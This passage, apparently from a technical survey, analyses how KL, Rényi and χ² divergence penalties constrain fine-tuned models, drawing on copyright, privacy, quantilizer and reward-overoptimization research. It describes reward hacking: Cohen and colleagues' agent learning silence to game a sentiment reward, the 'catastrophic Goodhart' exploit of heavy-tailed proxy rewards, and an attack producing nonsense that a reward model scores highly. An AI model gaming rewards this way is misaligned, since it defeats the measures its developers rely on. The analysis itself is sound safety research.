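The guarantee limits expected harm only to a multiple of the base model's. If the base model has a small chance of causing enormous harm, 100 times its expected harm may be unacceptable. The top fraction f must also contain actions that are good enough, and shrinking f to find better ones makes the quantilizer more like a maximiser.

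### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) use a divergence cap to limit copying in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. For each copyrighted work C in the training data, they choose a "safe" model that never had access to C, and this model takes the place of the base model. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every such work, its divergence from that work's safe model is at most k bits.

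If D_∞ is limited to k bits, the model is at most 2^k times as likely as the safe model to produce something substantially similar to C. A model that was not trained on a long text has an exponentially small chance of reproducing it, so even a large multiple of that chance is negligible. For example, if the safe model's chance is 2⁻²⁰⁰, a D_∞ limit of 20 bits keeps the model's chance to at most 2⁻¹⁸⁰, while a KL limit of 20 bits would allow it to reproduce the text about 10% of the time.

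Vyas and colleagues nevertheless offer KL as an alternative, on the condition that the log-ratio seldom strays far from its mean. The reason for the condition is easiest to see by splitting the copied outputs at a threshold t. Those with a log-ratio of at most t have a total probability of at most e^t times their probability under the safe model, and the rest have at most the total probability of all outputs with a log-ratio above t:

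p ≤ e^t·q + P_π(L > t)

If the log-ratio rarely exceeds a value slightly above KL, setting t to that value makes the second term small and gives a bound almost as strong as the one from D_∞. A modest KL does not ensure this, because the log-ratio can still have a long right tail that leaves the second term large.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two halves, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each. At least one of the two models, g₁ and g₂, is then safe for any given work. For each prompt, they define a combined model

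g(y) = min(g₁(y), g₂(y))/Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. No output can be more than 1/Z times as likely under g as under either of the two models. Z equals 1 minus the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. In one example, each model reproduces a different memorised text half the time and otherwise behaves like the other. The combined model reproduces neither text, and every other output becomes exactly twice as likely as under each original model, for a D_∞ of 1 bit.

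A second method avoids computing a new distribution over outputs. A developer samples from any existing model, rejects the output if its log-ratio to any safe model exceeds k, and tries again. If the chance of accepting a sample is ν, the resulting model is within k + log₂(1/ν) bits of each safe model. Setting the threshold at the median adds one bit to this bound and requires about two samples per response, but it may change the model's behaviour substantially.

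Some limits of the definition remain whichever divergence is used. If a user pastes a copyrighted text into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model will comply too, so the bound on the probability of copying is high. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting a text into a word processor. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) is more critical. It proves that a model can meet the definition and still enable verbatim copying, and points out that there is no guarantee across many prompts or for a single prompt derived from a work's ideas. Many prompts are a problem partly because divergences can add up, so a thousand responses that each stay within one bit of the safe model can together be a thousand bits away.

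### Differential privacy

Differential privacy compares the outputs of a procedure run with and without one person's record. *Rényi Differential Privacy* notes that the standard definition with parameter ε is equivalent to an upper bound of ε on D_∞, whereas its own definition bounds D_α at a chosen order α. In fine-tuning, the procedure is the whole training run, including its randomness. Generating a response is further processing of the trained weights, so the bound covers responses as well as weights.

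Suppose a model fine-tuned without one person's record would reveal her telephone number once in a billion responses. If training satisfies a limit of 1 nat at order 2, a model fine-tuned with her record will reveal it in at most 5.2·10⁻⁵ of responses, averaged over training runs. With the same limit at order 10, the ceiling is 2.0·10⁻⁸. These ceilings match those in the table above because the event bound applies to any pair of distributions.

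The guarantee from private fine-tuning compares two fine-tuned models whose training data differ by one record, so it does not directly limit how far either model has moved from the public model. Bounding that distance would require removing the records one at a time and adding up the limits. At order infinity, 10,000 records with a limit of 1 nat each give a total of 10,000 nats, which constrains almost nothing. Finite orders have only a weaker form of the triangle inequality, so chaining them gives an even looser bound. Private training usually works by adding noise, so even removing every record leaves the public model with noise added to its weights. The guarantee therefore limits how much one record can raise the probability of a rare output, but thousands of similar records can still raise it a great deal together.

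### When the base model is only an imitation

All of these ceilings are relative to q. If the base model gives a dangerous output more probability than a trusted person would, the output can still be common under a tight budget. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is likely when the base model learns by imitating people.

Their simplest result is that KL(trusted‖base) and KL(fine-tuned‖base) can both be small while KL(fine-tuned‖trusted) is infinite. Imitation training makes KL(trusted‖base) small, which requires the base model to give reasonable probability to whatever the trusted person does. But the base model may also give a little probability to things she never does. If it does, a fine-tuned model identical to the base model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted person.

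The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave. Each hypothesis is a program with a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight.

1. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrators, and write a second program that makes the same predictions until some event E first occurs and afterwards predicts near-optimal reward-seeking behaviour.
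2. The second program is longer by Δ bits, the length needed to describe E, the reward function, a target level of reward and a search procedure. It therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.
3. Until E occurs, both programs predict the data equally well, so no amount of ordinary data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. When E first occurs, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that predict reward-seeking. A reward-seeking policy is therefore within Δ bits of the imitator.

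Δ is small if E and the reward function are simple to describe, so an agent with a slightly larger budget can wait for E and then pursue reward in ways that no demonstrator would. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

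The theorem is stated for KL, but its proof shows that the imitator gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times its probability under the reward-seeking policy. This bounds the largest likelihood ratio, so D_∞ is also at most Δ bits, and a budget of Δ bits at any order allows the reward-seeking policy. A higher order makes it harder to amplify behavior to which the base model assigns very low probability, but here the base model assigns reward-seeking too much probability for a higher order to rule it out.

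Cohen and colleagues tested for the effect by fine-tuning an agent based on Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model, to play a teacher talking to a student. A sentiment classifier rewarded the teacher when the student's replies were positive. The policy had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each, and the silent exchanges were so short that many fitted into one conversation. Most of the KL divergence came at the start, because after a few empty replies the base model also gave high probability to more of them. With 10 nats, the agent moved partway towards the same behaviour. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the base model's teaching as better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat agent and 85% with the 10-nat agent.

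Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps saying nothing in even one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations, so they infer that the agent was further from the human writers than from the base model. Nobody measured the divergence from the human writers, and the experiment does not test the theorem directly. Mixtral is not the idealised imitator, and silence is simple for a different reason than the theorem's policies, which are simple because they maximise reward. Still, the agent in these runs used a modest divergence budget to lock the base model into a simple behaviour that people would rarely choose.

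They still prefer KL to total variation distance, which performs worse even with a perfect base model. A limit of c on total variation lets any output gain c in probability, however rare it was. They also prove that only reward-maximising actions gain probability under such a limit.

Their proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the base model. The imitator keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. The probabilities then sum to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, no action is more probable under the imitator than under the demonstrator. A fine-tuned model's KL divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its KL divergence from the demonstrator, and the same holds for Rényi divergences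 of every order. The combined model of Vyas and colleagues takes a minimum for much the same reason, but rescales the result instead of asking for help. No one yet knows how to compute a good approximation to the pessimistic imitator.

### The cost of a cap

A cap on the likelihood ratio restricts useful outputs as well as dangerous ones. If a base model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, a D_∞ limit of 1 nat holds the fine-tuned model to 2.7 in a million. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that D_∞ may be too strict for some uses and may rule out models that are arguably safe. Cohen and colleagues accept that keeping an agent close to human behaviour may limit how far it can surpass people.

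One reply is to lower the order. Suppose a useful technique appears in one base-model response in a million, and the developer wants it in 1% of responses. For each order, the next table gives the smallest budget that allows this increase and the exact maximum frequency of each of two dangerous outputs under that budget.

| Measure | Budget needed (nats) | Ceiling for q = 10⁻⁹ | Ceiling for q = 10⁻³ |
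|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.082 | 0.56% | 3.3% |
| D_1.5 | 1.37 | 0.10% | 11% |
| D_2 | 4.61 | 0.032% | 32% |
| D_∞ | 9.21 | 0.001% | no limit |

The higher orders still give the one-in-a-billion output a lower maximum probability, but the advantage of D_∞ over KL has shrunk from a factor of 20 million to under 600. For the one-in-a-thousand output, the ranking reverses. A D_∞ limit that lets one output become 10,000 times as common allows the same multiple for every output, while KL grows with the total probability that moves. A dangerous output exactly as rare as the useful one can reach 1% under all four measures.

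The advantage of a high order also disappears when fine-tuning is meant to make an output the norm. Raising a one-in-a-million output to 90% of responses takes 12.1 nats of KL, 13.6 of D_2 and 13.7 of D_∞. The order matters most for outputs that remain uncommon after fine-tuning.

What a lower order gives up is control over the largest ratios. Applying Markov's inequality to exp((α − 1)L) shows that, except with probability δ over the fine-tuned model's responses, the log-ratio is at most

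D_α + log(1/δ)/(α − 1)

*Deep Generative Models, Synthetic Tabular Data, and Differential Privacy* (2023) gives the corresponding rule for converting a Rényi privacy guarantee into a standard one that may fail with probability δ. If D_α is 1 nat and δ is one in a million, the log-ratio is at most 2.5 nats at order 10, 14.8 at order 2 and 139 at order 1.1.

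## Can a penalty on divergence stop a model from exploiting extreme rewards?

Even a rare response can raise the average reward a great deal if its score is high enough. Limiting how common such responses can become therefore limits the average reward only if extreme scores are rare enough under the base model. A KL limit is enough if the probability of a high score falls at least exponentially as the score increases. If the probability falls more slowly (a heavy tail), a policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence, and only a limit on a Rényi divergence of high enough order bounds the average reward. This bound applies to the proxy reward, so the gold reward can still fall.

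### Light tails and the square root of KL

The solution of the KL-penalised objective gives a ceiling on reward almost immediately. The largest value that the objective can take is β log Z, and Z is the mean of exp(r/β) under the base model, so for every policy π and every β above 0

E_π[r] ≤ β KL(π‖π0) + β log E_π0[exp(r/β)]

Let μ be the base model's average reward. The reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if log E_π0[exp(λ(r − μ))] is at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ. A Gaussian reward meets this condition with equality when σ is its standard deviation. Setting λ = 1/β gives

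E_π[r] − μ ≤ β KL + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every β, and the right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2KL), where its two terms are equal. The result is the square-root bound:

E_π[r] − μ ≤ √(2σ²·KL)

A KL divergence limit of 1 nat allows a gain of at most 1.4σ, and a limit of 10 nats allows 4.5σ. The bound is exact when fine-tuning shifts a Gaussian reward distribution without changing its spread, since a shift of m produces a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²) nats. For best-of-1,000 sampling with Gaussian rewards, the bound is 3.44σ and the true gain is 3.24σ.

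Mroueh uses this bound to explain why several groups had found reward rising in proportion to √KL. The derivation assumes nothing about the training method, so a better algorithm cannot beat the bound. Larger gains are possible only if the base model's rewards have heavier tails. If the tails fall roughly exponentially, the bound increases by c·KL, where c measures the scale of the tail. In the earlier example with Exp(1) rewards and β = 2, a KL of 0.307 nats raised the average reward from 1 to 2. The adjusted bound, with σ and c both 1, allows a gain of 1.09.

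Any bounded reward is sub-Gaussian, with σ at most half the width of its range. But reward models usually end in a linear layer whose output is unbounded, so Mroueh makes an assumption about the tails of the reward distribution under the base model.

He also gives a refinement that uses the fine-tuned model's rewards. If these are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_π, then for every order α between 0 and 1

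E_π[r] − μ ≤ √(2[(1 − α)σ_π² + ασ²]·D_α(π‖π0)/α)

As α tends to 1, this becomes the square-root bound. As α tends to 0, it becomes √(2σ_π²·KL(π0‖π)), which uses the other direction of KL. The refinement can help when fine-tuning makes rewards less variable. Suppose rewards are Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base model, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 under the fine-tuned model. The true gain is 2, the square-root bound gives 2.15, order 1/2 gives 2.13, and the limit at order 0 gives 2.10.

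Rényi divergences of order α below 1 do not help against extreme rewards, because any exploit that satisfies a KL limit also satisfies the same limit on D_α.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The square-root bound requires the mean of exp(r/β) under the base model to be finite. A reward is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t, multiplied by e^(at), tends to infinity as t grows, for every a above 0. For such a reward, this mean is infinite for every β, and the KL-penalised objective has no optimum.

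Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove how badly KL can fail in this case. If the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε above 0 there is a policy whose average reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence is below ε. The construction is short:

1. Choose a gain c and a high threshold t. Let q(t) be the base model's probability of a reward above t.
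2. Raise the total probability of these responses from q(t) to c/t by multiplying each one's probability by the same factor. Scale down all other responses to compensate.
3. The probability moved is c/t − q(t), and moving it raises the reward by at least about t. Because the mean is finite, t·q(t) tends to 0, so the total gain tends to at least c as t grows.
4. The KL divergence is at most (c/t)·log(1/q(t)). A heavy tail means that log(1/q(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence tends to 0.

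Suppose a base-model response scores above t with probability q(t) = exp(−√t), which makes the average reward 2. A fine-tuned model can raise that average by 100 if one in 10,000 of its responses scores above t = one million, and the KL divergence is then 0.10 nats. Raising t to 100 million lowers the divergence to 0.01 nats for the same gain. With an exponential tail, q(t) = exp(−t), the same gain would require about 100 nats at either threshold. The order-2 divergence D_2 makes the exploit easy to detect, since it is 982 nats for the square-root tail with t at one million.

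The argument also applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished response. Multiplying each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward defines a new distribution over responses, which determines the next-token probabilities.

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is the gold reward and X is the error. If V is light-tailed and the KL divergence tends to 0, the same kind of bound as before shows that V can rise no further than the base model's average, while the proxy reward can grow without limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation fails to improve V, not that the model necessarily gets worse.

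The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed β, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together. They are more worried about training that adjusts β to hold KL near a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the proxy reward is already large, they argue, a policy with KL held fixed gains more by making its exploits more extreme and letting ordinary quality decline than by maintaining that quality. Extreme exploits are also hard to find because reinforcement learning can reinforce only the responses it samples. In the example above, a reward over a million has probability e^(−1000) under the base model, so training would have to reach it through a series of less extreme exploits.

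### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues checked the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and had Starling score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, because one outlier suggested a heavy tail but a standard estimate of the tail's weight was consistent with a light one.

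Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses, and its log-probability under the Llama model was −1,340. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats but gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

The 2024 tests covered two models, and no search can cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. A model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, so its rewards cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. The practical question is whether they look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

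Light tails alone do not make the gold reward safe either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the gold reward V and the error X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the average gold reward without limit. The result can fail without independence. In one of their examples, V is standard normal, and X has variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Almost all very high proxy rewards then come from large errors on responses of middling quality. As the required proxy reward rises, the average of V tends to 1, the top of that range. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the conclusion is the same.) They suspect that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw overoptimization even though reward models appear light-tailed.

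### A reward ceiling from Rényi divergence

Zhang and colleagues look for a measure that does limit heavy-tailed rewards, and begin with a selection problem in which KL fails. There are n independent numbers, each of which exceeds x with probability exp(−x^θ), where θ is below 1. A selection rule picks the largest with probability 1/log n and otherwise picks one at random. The mutual information between the numbers and the selection is a KL divergence that measures how much the selection depends on the numbers. It never exceeds 1 nat, yet the average selected number grows without limit as n increases.

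For θ = 1/2, a number chosen at random averages 2. The selected number averages 17 when there are a million to choose from and 31 when there are a trillion. Between those two cases, the mutual information rises only from 0.74 to 0.84 nats, while the same quantity built from D_2 rises from 8.6 to 21 nats. If the numbers are the rewards of n base-model responses, the selector is a policy that occasionally uses best-of-n and otherwise answers as the base model would.

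Zhang and colleagues replace KL with what they call a shifted-log divergence:

E_π[(log(w + A))^(1/θ)]

The constant A is at least 1, which keeps the logarithm from becoming negative. With θ = 1 the divergence is close to KL, and with θ = 1/2 it is roughly the average squared log-ratio. The power 1/θ matches the tail of the reward distribution under the base model. A reward of x has a base probability of about exp(−x^θ), so making it common takes a log-ratio of about x^θ, and raising that to the power 1/θ recovers x. A also makes a model's divergence from itself greater than zero, which is unusual for a divergence.

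The reward bound rests on an inequality for non-negative numbers x and y:

x·y ≤ x·[2 log(x + A)]^(1/θ) + exp(y^θ)

If y is at most [2 log(x + A)]^(1/θ), the first term on the right is enough. If y is larger, then x is less than exp(y^θ/2), and for a large enough A the second term exceeds the product. Now let x be the likelihood ratio w and let y be |r − μ|/C, where the scale C is large enough that exp(y^θ) averages at most 2 under the base model. Averaging both sides over the base model's responses bounds the reward gain by the shifted-log divergence. Jensen's inequality then bounds that divergence by a Rényi divergence of any order above 1, so that

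E_π[r] − μ ≤ C·(2^(1/θ)·[D_α + k]^(1/θ) + 2)

where k depends only on α and θ. A fixed limit on D_α therefore caps the average proxy reward, which a KL limit cannot do when θ is below 1.

Keeping only responses with rewards above t produces a divergence of about t^θ nats at every order and raises the average reward by about t. No valid bound can therefore grow more slowly than D_α to the power 1/θ, and this bound grows at that rate. For small changes, however, it is very loose. With θ = 1/2 and order 2, the constants in the proof give k ≈ 9.1, and the bound allows a gain of 335C even when the two models are identical. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a tighter limit for small changes, equal to the standard deviation of the base model's rewards times √χ². For the tail exp(−√x) and a D_2 of 1 nat, that limit is 5.9. At large divergences, the Cauchy–Schwarz limit is the looser of the two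 because √χ² grows exponentially with D_2.

### The policy that a Rényi limit favours

To find the best policy under a limit on D_α, write the average reward as E_π0[w·r]. The constraints are that w averages 1 and that w^α does not exceed its permitted average. With multipliers t and λ for these constraints, the best ratio for each response maximises

(r − t)·w − λ·w^α

Setting the derivative to zero gives a positive ratio where r exceeds t. Elsewhere the best ratio is zero. Hence

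w ∝ (r − t)₊^(1/(α−1))

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. (If the limit is loose enough to put all the probability on the highest-scoring responses, that is the optimum instead.)

Under a KL penalty, the ratio of the optimal policy's probability to the base model's grows exponentially with the reward. At order 2, the ratio is linear in the reward above a threshold t, so a response ten units above t has ten times the ratio of a response one unit above it. χ²-penalised preference training uses this form. At order 11, a response must be 1,024 times as far above t to have twice the ratio. As α tends to infinity, all responses above t have the same ratio and the policy becomes a quantilizer.

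The slower growth of the ratio restrains the influence of very high rewards. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation with limiting the influence of extreme rewards, but it removes low-reward responses, however common they were under the base model.

### How high the order must be

Zhang and colleagues' bound covers tails of the form exp(−x^θ), for which any Rényi order above 1 is enough. Pareto tails are heavier. If rewards follow a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.5, the probability of exceeding t is t^(−1.5) for t above 1, the average reward is 3, and the variance is infinite.

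Kwa and colleagues illustrate their theorem by raising the probability of rewards above t to t^(−0.8), and a penalty on D_2 does not prevent the same change here. Rewards above t average 3t, so the policy's expected reward rises by about 3t^0.2, which grows without limit as t increases. The chi-squared divergence is about (t^(−0.8))²/t^(−1.5) = t^(−0.1), which tends to 0, so D_2 does too.

| Threshold t | Average reward | KL | D_2 | D_4 |
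|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 33 | 7·10⁻⁴ | 0.27 | 5.0 |
| 10¹⁰ | 303 | 1.5·10⁻⁷ | 0.095 | 10.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 30,003 | 3·10⁻¹⁵ | 0.010 | 20.0 |

D_2 falls very slowly as the exploit's score rises, and the score has to reach ten billion before D_2 drops below 0.1 nats. KL is already negligible in the first row. In the illustration by Kwa and colleagues, the tail falls as t^(−3) and χ² instead grows as t^1.4, so a limit on D_2 would rule the exploit out.

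With a different exponent, the policy can also exploit the reward under higher-order penalties. If the policy raises the probability to t^(−b), the reward grows without limit as t grows, provided b is below 1. The extra term in the mean of w^α is t^(1.5(α−1) − bα), which goes to zero when b exceeds 1.5(α − 1)/α. Some b meets both conditions whenever α is below 3.

For orders above 3, Hölder's inequality gives a ceiling. With non-negative rewards,

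E_π[r] ≤ exp((α − 1)D_α/α)·(E_π0[r^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α)

At order 4, the mean of r^(4/3) is 9, so limiting D_4 to 1 nat keeps the average reward to at most about 11. At order 3, the bound requires the mean of r^1.5 to be finite, but it is infinite, and policies can again have unlimited reward. Zhang and colleagues assume that the corresponding moment is finite when they derive the optimal policy, so their formula also requires an order above 3 for this reward distribution.

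When the reward has a tail index a above 1, a limit on Rényi divergence is sure to bound the average reward only if the order exceeds a/(a − 1). The order must be above 1.5 for an index of 3 and above 11 for an index of 1.1. No finite order works for every reward with a finite mean. A limit on D_∞ does, because the average of a non-negative reward under the fine-tuned model is at most exp(D_∞) times its average under the base model.

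### Limits and penalties behave differently

The reward ceilings above assume a hard limit on divergence. Trainers usually subtract a penalty from the reward instead, and for heavy tails the two are not interchangeable. Take the tail exp(−√x) again, and consider the policy that keeps only base-model responses with rewards above t. These have probability exp(−√t), so D_α is √t at every order, including infinity, and the average reward is above t. The penalised objective is then at least

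t − β√t

which grows without limit for every β. A penalty proportional to D_α therefore has no optimum, whatever the order. It still improves on KL in one respect, since the reward can grow without limit only if the divergence does too, and a trainer monitoring the divergence would see it rise.

Penalising the exponential moment itself, rather than its logarithm, limits the net gain from extreme rewards whenever the reward has finite variance under the base model. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the reward gain minus β·χ² is at most that variance divided by 4β. For the tail exp(−√x), this bound is 5/β.

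### What happens to the gold reward

Limiting the proxy reward does not guarantee quality. Kwa and colleagues also study a policy that samples from the base model and keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They prove that if the error is independent of the gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold reward returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. This kind of filtered policy has the same D_α at every order, so raising the order does not change the result.

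Suppose the gold reward is standard normal and the error follows the Pareto distribution above. Keeping the top 1% of responses by proxy reward raises the average proxy reward from 3 to about 65 and raises the average gold reward by 0.07. Keeping the top 0.1% raises the average proxy reward to about 300, but the average gold reward is then only 0.015 above the base model's. D_∞ rises from 4.6 to 6.9 nats between the two cases. A tighter limit on D_∞ would have prevented the Second step, but the divergence alone does not show where the gold reward peaks.

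Mroueh shows that if the proxy reward is within η of the gold reward for every response, the gains in the two rewards over the base model differ by at most 2η times the total variation distance between the models. This bound does not apply to heavy-tailed errors, because they have no such η. He also derives an upper bound on the gold reward that is lower than the proxy's if the proxy overestimates quality more as the policy moves away from the base model. This is consistent with the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured, but Mroueh assumes the overestimation and does not predict when it will occur.

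Bounding the reward is an alternative to a stricter divergence. It rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can create new errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes steering training towards flat regions, which its theory links to a more accurate reward model. The paper reports higher win rates, as judged by a GPT model.

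### Experiments with orders 1 to 10

Zhang and colleagues tested Rényi penalties by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight language model. They first trained it on example conversations, then ran reinforcement learning for up to 1,500 steps against a proxy reward model with 0.5 billion parameters. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scored each response against three others to the same prompt. The gold reward came from a stronger reward model with 1.7 billion parameters that was not used in training. Every ten steps, they evaluated the policy on 128 held-out prompts.

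To produce heavy tails, they standardised the proxy reward and raised its absolute value to a power κ of 1, 6, 8 or 10, keeping the sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but moves extreme scores further apart. With κ = 8, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They fixed β at 1 and tested every whole-number order from 1 (KL) to 10.

With the KL penalty and κ above 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. At orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. When plotted against the proxy reward, the gold reward eventually fell under KL but kept rising at the higher orders over the range those runs covered.

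The pattern is consistent with the theory, but fixing β at 1 made the higher-order penalties stronger. For orders above 1, D_α is at least as large as KL, and for a Gaussian shift it is α times KL. If fine-tuning only shifts a Gaussian reward distribution, the optimum at order 10 has a tenth of the reward gain and a hundredth of the KL divergence of the optimum at order 1. A run held that close to the base model may never reach the point where the gold reward starts to fall. A KL penalty with β = 10 would have the same effect in this Gaussian case, but Zhang and colleagues did not vary β.

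The paper's plots of reward against divergence are inconclusive, partly because the paper does not define the divergence on the horizontal axis. If each curve uses its own order, a Rényi divergence of 10 at order 10 could describe the same policy as a KL divergence of 1. The evaluation also used only 16 prompts to estimate Rényi divergence, and the paper reports no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds.

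GRPO may have weakened the heavy tails as well. The usual version subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of four, the result is always between −2 and 2, however extreme the raw reward. The paper does not state whether its training included this step. If it did, the power transform mainly changed how much one response stood out from the other three, and a reward of a million had little more influence than a reward of a thousand.

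In a second test, Zhang and colleagues added random noise with a heavy upper tail to the proxy reward and ran the penalty at orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The gold reward again rose and levelled off at every noise setting. The higher-order runs were therefore stable under another kind of heavy tail, but the test included no KL run for comparison.

The last experiment used extreme rewards that came from weaknesses in a reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,000 prompts with a published attack method, which rewards outputs that a target reward model scores highly even when the text is nonsense. A separate, older reward model scored the text as a stand-in for the gold reward. With the KL penalty, the target model's score kept rising, but the older model's score rose and then fell, and the target scores had a heavier upper tail. At orders 2 and 4, both models' scores rose and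 then levelled off, and order 4 reduced the tail most.

This is better evidence that heavy tails can arise in practice, because training produced them without a transform or added noise. It also limits what can be concluded from the light tails that Kwa and colleagues found in 2024, since a policy trained to attack a reward model can reach scores that ordinary sampling misses. Fixing β at 1 for all three orders again weakens the comparison between penalties. Tuning β separately for each order, and comparing gold rewards at equal KL and at equal proxy reward, would show whether the higher orders prevent the exploit or only slow the policy's movement towards it.

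## Why do some alignment methods penalise chi-squared divergence?

A reward model learns from responses that the base model wrote, so it is least reliable on responses that the base model seldom writes, and fine-tuning can make those responses common. The chi-squared divergence bounds the resulting error. If the reward model's typical error on base-model responses is ε, its average error on the fine-tuned model's responses is at most ε·√(1 + χ²). KL gives no comparable bound. A χ² penalty therefore guards against ordinary estimation error, whereas Zhang and colleagues designed their Rényi penalties for heavy-tailed rewards.

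### How reward errors grow away from the data

Let e(y) be the learned reward of a response minus its gold reward, and let ε² be the mean of e² over the base model's responses. Multiplying by w turns an average over the base model's responses into an average over the fine-tuned model's, so

E_π[|e|] = E_π0[w·|e|] ≤ √(E_π0[w²])·√(E_π0[e²]) = ε·√(1 + χ²)

The middle step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which is Hölder's inequality with both exponents equal to 2. The last step uses E_π0[w²] = 1 + χ².

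Work on learning from fixed datasets has its own name for 1 + χ², the coverage coefficient:

C = E_π[w] = 1 + χ² = exp(D_2)

The coverage coefficient C is the average likelihood ratio over a policy's own responses. It is 1 for the base model, and when it is 100, the reward model's error on the policy's responses can be ten times its typical error. Because C is an average, a few responses can account for most of its value, so some analyses use the whole coverage profile instead.

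Suppose a reward model is accurate except on one kind of response, which the base model gives once in 10,000 samples and which the reward model overrates by 10. Its typical error ε is 0.1. If fine-tuning raises this kind of response to half of all outputs, the average error becomes 5. The coverage coefficient is 2,500, so the inequality limits the average error to √2,500 × 0.1 = 5. The KL divergence is 3.9 nats. A filter that keeps a fixed 2% of the base model's responses has the same KL divergence, but its coverage coefficient is 50 and its average error cannot exceed 0.71.

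Order 2 is the relevant order because fitting a reward model controls its mean squared error. Hölder's inequality pairs the mean of w^α with the mean of |e|^(α/(α−1)), and the exponent on the error is 2 when α = 2. A developer who knew only the mean absolute error would need D_∞, and one who knew the mean fourth power of the error could use order 4/3.

The relative difference between the measures grows with the amount of data. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the reward model is wrong by 1 on a set of responses with base probability 1/n, which a sample of n responses can easily miss. With a KL limit of 1 nat, the largest possible average error falls from 22% to 9.5% as n rises from a thousand to a million. With the same limit on D_2, it falls from 4.2% to 0.13%.

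Adding a constant to every score changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, so only the error in the estimated reward gain over the base model matters. Let e be the error in a response's score, w the fine-tuned model's probability of that response divided by the base model's, and ε the root-mean-square of e over base-model responses. If e averages zero over those responses, the error in the gain is E_π0[(w − 1)·e], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds it by ε·√χ².

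### How the penalty's shape limits large ratios

KL and χ² both belong to the family of f-divergences, which have the form D_f = E_π0[f(w)] for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. To find the best policy under such a penalty, maximise E_π0[w·r − β f(w)] while keeping the average of w at 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives

r(y) = β f′(w(y)) + constant

wherever the best ratio is above zero. The faster f′ rises, the more slowly the likelihood ratio grows with the reward.

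Suppose one response has a base probability of one in a million and a reward of 1, and every other response has a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the optimum gives the rare response the following probabilities.

| Penalty | f(w) | Probability of the rare response |
|---|---|---|
| half of χ² | (w − 1)²/2 | 3 in a million |
| KL(π‖π0) | w log w | 7.4 in a million |
| KL(π0‖π) | −log w | 50% |
| twice Jensen–Shannon | w log w − (w + 1) log[(w + 1)/2] | 84% |

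The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of the two models from their equal mixture. Its slope f′ levels off at log 2, and the slope for KL(π0‖π) levels off at 0. With either divergence, as a rare response becomes more common, the penalty for each added unit of probability eventually hardly increases. A large enough reward can then move much of the policy's probability to a response that the base model almost never gives. Replacing KL with another f-divergence therefore protects against this only if the new penalty rises faster than KL's at large ratios.

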